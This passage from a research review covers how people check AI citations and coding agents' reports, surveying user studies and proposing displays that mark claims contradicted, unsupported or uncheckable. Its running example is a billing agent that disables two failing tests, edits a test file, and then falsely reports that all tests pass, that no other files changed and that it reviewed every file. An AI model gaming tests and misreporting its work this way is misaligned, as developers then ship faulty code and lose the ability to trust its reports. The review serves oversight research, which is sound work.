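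Later studies also found that readers check few citations. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. Clicks can be even rarer in ordinary web searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written overview.

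Many searches are casual, whereas a developer about to release billing software has more reason to check. The students are a closer comparison because their task was to judge accuracy, though they had no stake in the answers.

People who do check may not do so independently. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make people feel they needed to check them. When participants did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. Similarly, a developer who opens only E8 because the billing agent cited it would miss the disabled tests in E7.

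### Evidence the reader can see at once

Readers can learn little from a web address about whether a claim is true, but results are more encouraging when the citation displays the evidence itself.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a citation to a log. Their chatbot analyses records of visits to a shopping website. For example, it might report that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between adding something to a cart and checking out. When a reader hovers over the number, a panel lists the steps behind it. The chatbot selected visitors from South Africa on mobile devices, found that 67.3% had added something to a cart and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The reader can see that 31.3% is a share of all the selected visitors, not just those who added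 something to a cart.

The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated the accuracy of claims shown with these citations, with the program code behind them, or with no explanation. In the first experiment, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained planted errors, and people rated those claims as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation.

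A checker should produce this pattern, raising trust in true claims and lowering it in false ones. But Law and colleagues measured the two effects in separate experiments, and they measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not what people did as a result. Participants were also specifically assigned to review claims, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often a busy reader would hover over a number. "All 43 tests pass" would suit this treatment well because a small panel could display "41 pass, 2 skipped", but the evidence for a claim to have reviewed 240 proofs would be harder to fit.

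Lower trust does not always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links claims in answers about scientific literature to their evidence. When participants used the interface, they trusted the language model less, by 0.44 standard deviations, but they did not rely on its answers significantly less or feel significantly less confident. One explanation the researchers suggest is that time pressure kept several participants from making many edits.

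### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who mostly checked agents' work after it was finished. They described several shortcuts besides treating passed tests as proof. Some reviewed the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. This is risky because agents in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions abandoned over a quarter of their planned steps. Others skimmed the agent's explanations and its summary of changes. One said that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said", a judgment that compares two things the agent wrote.

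Some developers also relied on the agent more when they knew less about the subject, for example when the code used an unfamiliar library. Unsupported claims are most dangerous to these readers, who may also find raw log entries hardest to interpret. But one developer read and approved every line when the code would become part of a larger system.

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers while the coding agent Cline wrote a script to find and copy data in Excel files. The engineers concentrated while planning the job, but two of them looked away from the screen while Cline worked. When Cline presented a large block of results, another said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

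In a study by Catalan and colleagues, four engineers mainly checked whether the right Excel file had appeared. Only the one who found something wrong with the output investigated further. A study of four people doing one short task can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that readers could miss faults in a report that don't show in the output. If a test run passed, for example, nothing would prompt such a reader to ask whether the agent had skipped any tests.

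### Two tests of better displays

Two experiments tested whether a better display of an agent's work helps people catch its mistakes. In both, people judged answers from agents that had browsed the web, and half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed their display after two earlier studies. In the first, 12 employees of a technology firm used Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

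The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. On wrong answers, participants made the right judgement 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text containing citations, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each design had different tasks and only two wrong answers, so the ranking is uncertain. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a reason for caution about session graphs such as LEDGER's, because an agent can carry out a step badly even when the sequence of steps is sensible.

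The final display combined the checklist with links to the relevant screenshots and parts of the agent's record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. The researchers assigned these marks by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met it.

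HANSEL uses a model to pick out the pages that an agent relied on. It reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place and highlights the relevant parts. A reader can see, for example, that the agent looked for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, then correct the search on the spot. The comparison display gave participants only the answer, links to the pages and the agent's full list of steps, which HANSEL's display also included.

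The table combines published figures with counts calculated from them. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: ordinary record | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: checklist | *HANSEL*: links | *HANSEL*: evidence pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants got it right when the agent was wrong | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Participants got it right when the agent was right | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
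| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that participants' accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the checklist, which they do not consider a meaningful improvement. The whole increase came from two correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected, and the checklist did not help them catch any more errors.

Participants caught errors faster with the checklist, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they had used the checklist, at 4.82 compared with 3.64. There were only 11 such cases with each display, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The researchers suspect that the conspicuous green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the ticks.

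The ticks repeated the agent's own account, whereas a log-based checker would replace some of them with crosses, so the experiment is best read as a test of what happens when marks are wrong. Real checkers will also sometimes tick claims that should get crosses. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, more than half of the claims that the model judge passed were unsupported.

The 14 participants in the *HANSEL* study took an average of 130 seconds on the tasks they got right when they had evidence pages, compared with 168 seconds when they had links, and they reported less effort. Their confidence rose by a large amount, but the small gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Some participants used the evidence pages to start their own check. Others confirmed only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were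 correct.

Participants used the evidence pages in all 56 trials, whereas people rarely click on chatbot citations. However, participants were told to submit a correct answer, and a researcher was present throughout. The authors acknowledge that this may have encouraged more checking than people would do on their own.

### How to show the verdicts

No published experiment appears to have compared how many false claims developers catch in the same work report with and without log-based verdicts. Existing results still favour some designs over others.

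A checker should put the evidence beside the claim. Most readers will probably not look up a bare "E8", so the display should include the words that support or contradict the claim, such as "41 pass, 2 skipped". This has the best experimental support of the choices discussed here. Law and colleagues found that it moved people's judgements in the right direction, and *HANSEL* found that it saved time.

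Contradicted, unsupported and uncheckable claims need separate marks, since each calls for a different response. A contradicted claim needs a correction, while an unsupported one may need another test. If a claim can't be checked against the log, the reader has to ask the agent or look elsewhere. Most of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker failed to certify were traceable, so a mark for missing support should not look like a mark for falsehood. Law and colleagues describe a simpler scheme in the Gemini app, which marks accurate claims green and dubious ones red in some answers. In an agent's report, a single colour for dubious claims would make a false test count look the same as an untested bug fix.

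Separate marks have been only partly tested. Participants in the previous study asked for unknown requirements to be distinguished from contradicted ones, and the checklist did this, but the researchers changed many other features at the same time. Splitting "unknown" into unsupported and uncheckable is only a proposal.

The display should begin with the few claims that matter most. One participant in the checklist study expected to check only some of the requirements because there were so many. False alarms make a long list worse, since about half the flags can be wrong when false reports are rare.

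Choosing the important items automatically is difficult. Sun and colleagues tested this with 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. Eight models received only the record from before the objection and had to identify the decision that the user should have been asked to verify. Organising the record into a graph of related actions and evidence raised the scores of seven models, but the best reached only 0.52 out of 1. The benchmark did not test whether people check more carefully when they see these decisions first. Fixed rules can at least put contradicted claims and required disclosures, such as disabled tests, at the top.

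Here is how the billing report might look under these rules, with one sentence added about the agent's reasons.

| Claim | Mark | Evidence beside it |
|---|---|---|
| "All 43 tests pass" | Contradicted | 41 passed and 2 were skipped (E8). The agent disabled both after they failed (E6, E7) |
| "I changed no other files" | Contradicted | The agent edited the test file (E7) |
| "I reviewed all six files" | Unsupported | It opened two files and saw a few lines of a third (E1–E4) |
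| "I fixed the rounding bug" | Unsupported | It edited tax.py (E5), but no test confirms the fix |
| "I skipped the tests because they were out of date" | Not checkable | The log does not record the agent's reasons |

If the checker covered only part of the report, the report should say so with a line such as "Checked 6 of 9 claims" and visibly label the three unchecked claims, instead of carrying an overall "verified" badge. Nobody has tested this choice directly, but the effect of the green ticks on confidence is a reason to take it seriously.

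### Trust in what nobody checked

Marking some sentences with citations or warnings may make readers trust the unmarked ones more. None of these experiments measured that effect, but several results suggest it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, one citation raised trust in an answer of up to three sentences as much as five citations did, whichever parts of the answer it supported. In the study of the three summaries, one participant accepted a wrong answer because it came with "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". The evidence was real, but the list of criteria was incomplete.

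The unmarked claims are also likely to be the riskier ones. Most of the false or unsupported claims that Yang and colleagues classified overstated the success of the task, which is harder to check than an edit or a copied number. A report could therefore show ticks beside many routine actions and leave "the bug is fixed" unmarked. Marking only problems would not fully solve this, because a reader might take the absence of a warning as approval.

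The best reply is that any pointer makes checking faster. A reader who doubts a sentence can go straight to E8 instead of searching hundreds of entries, and the time saved in both agent experiments supports this. But the saving matters only if people check. Suppose the difference in the *HANSEL* study is real, and people who check catch 68% of the agent's wrong answers with evidence pages and 61% with links. If the evidence pages reassured readers so much that only 44% checked instead of 50%, readers would catch slightly fewer errors overall. The experiments can't rule out such a drop, because the researchers told everyone to check.

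The case for citations is much stronger when ordinary readers aren't the only ones who use them. An auditor can use them to check a sample of claims, and a program can follow every citation, whereas a person may tire or feel reassured and stop checking. Even if no reader opens a citation, a report can be safer to rely on if software has used the citations to find a false test count and corrected it in the text.

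The right experiment on readers would plant a false claim among the sentences a checker had not covered. Some developers would see the report with marks on the other sentences, and some would see it without marks. If the first group missed the false claim more often, the marks would be making readers worse at catching errors in sentences the checker had not covered, an effect that the checker's detection rate does not measure.
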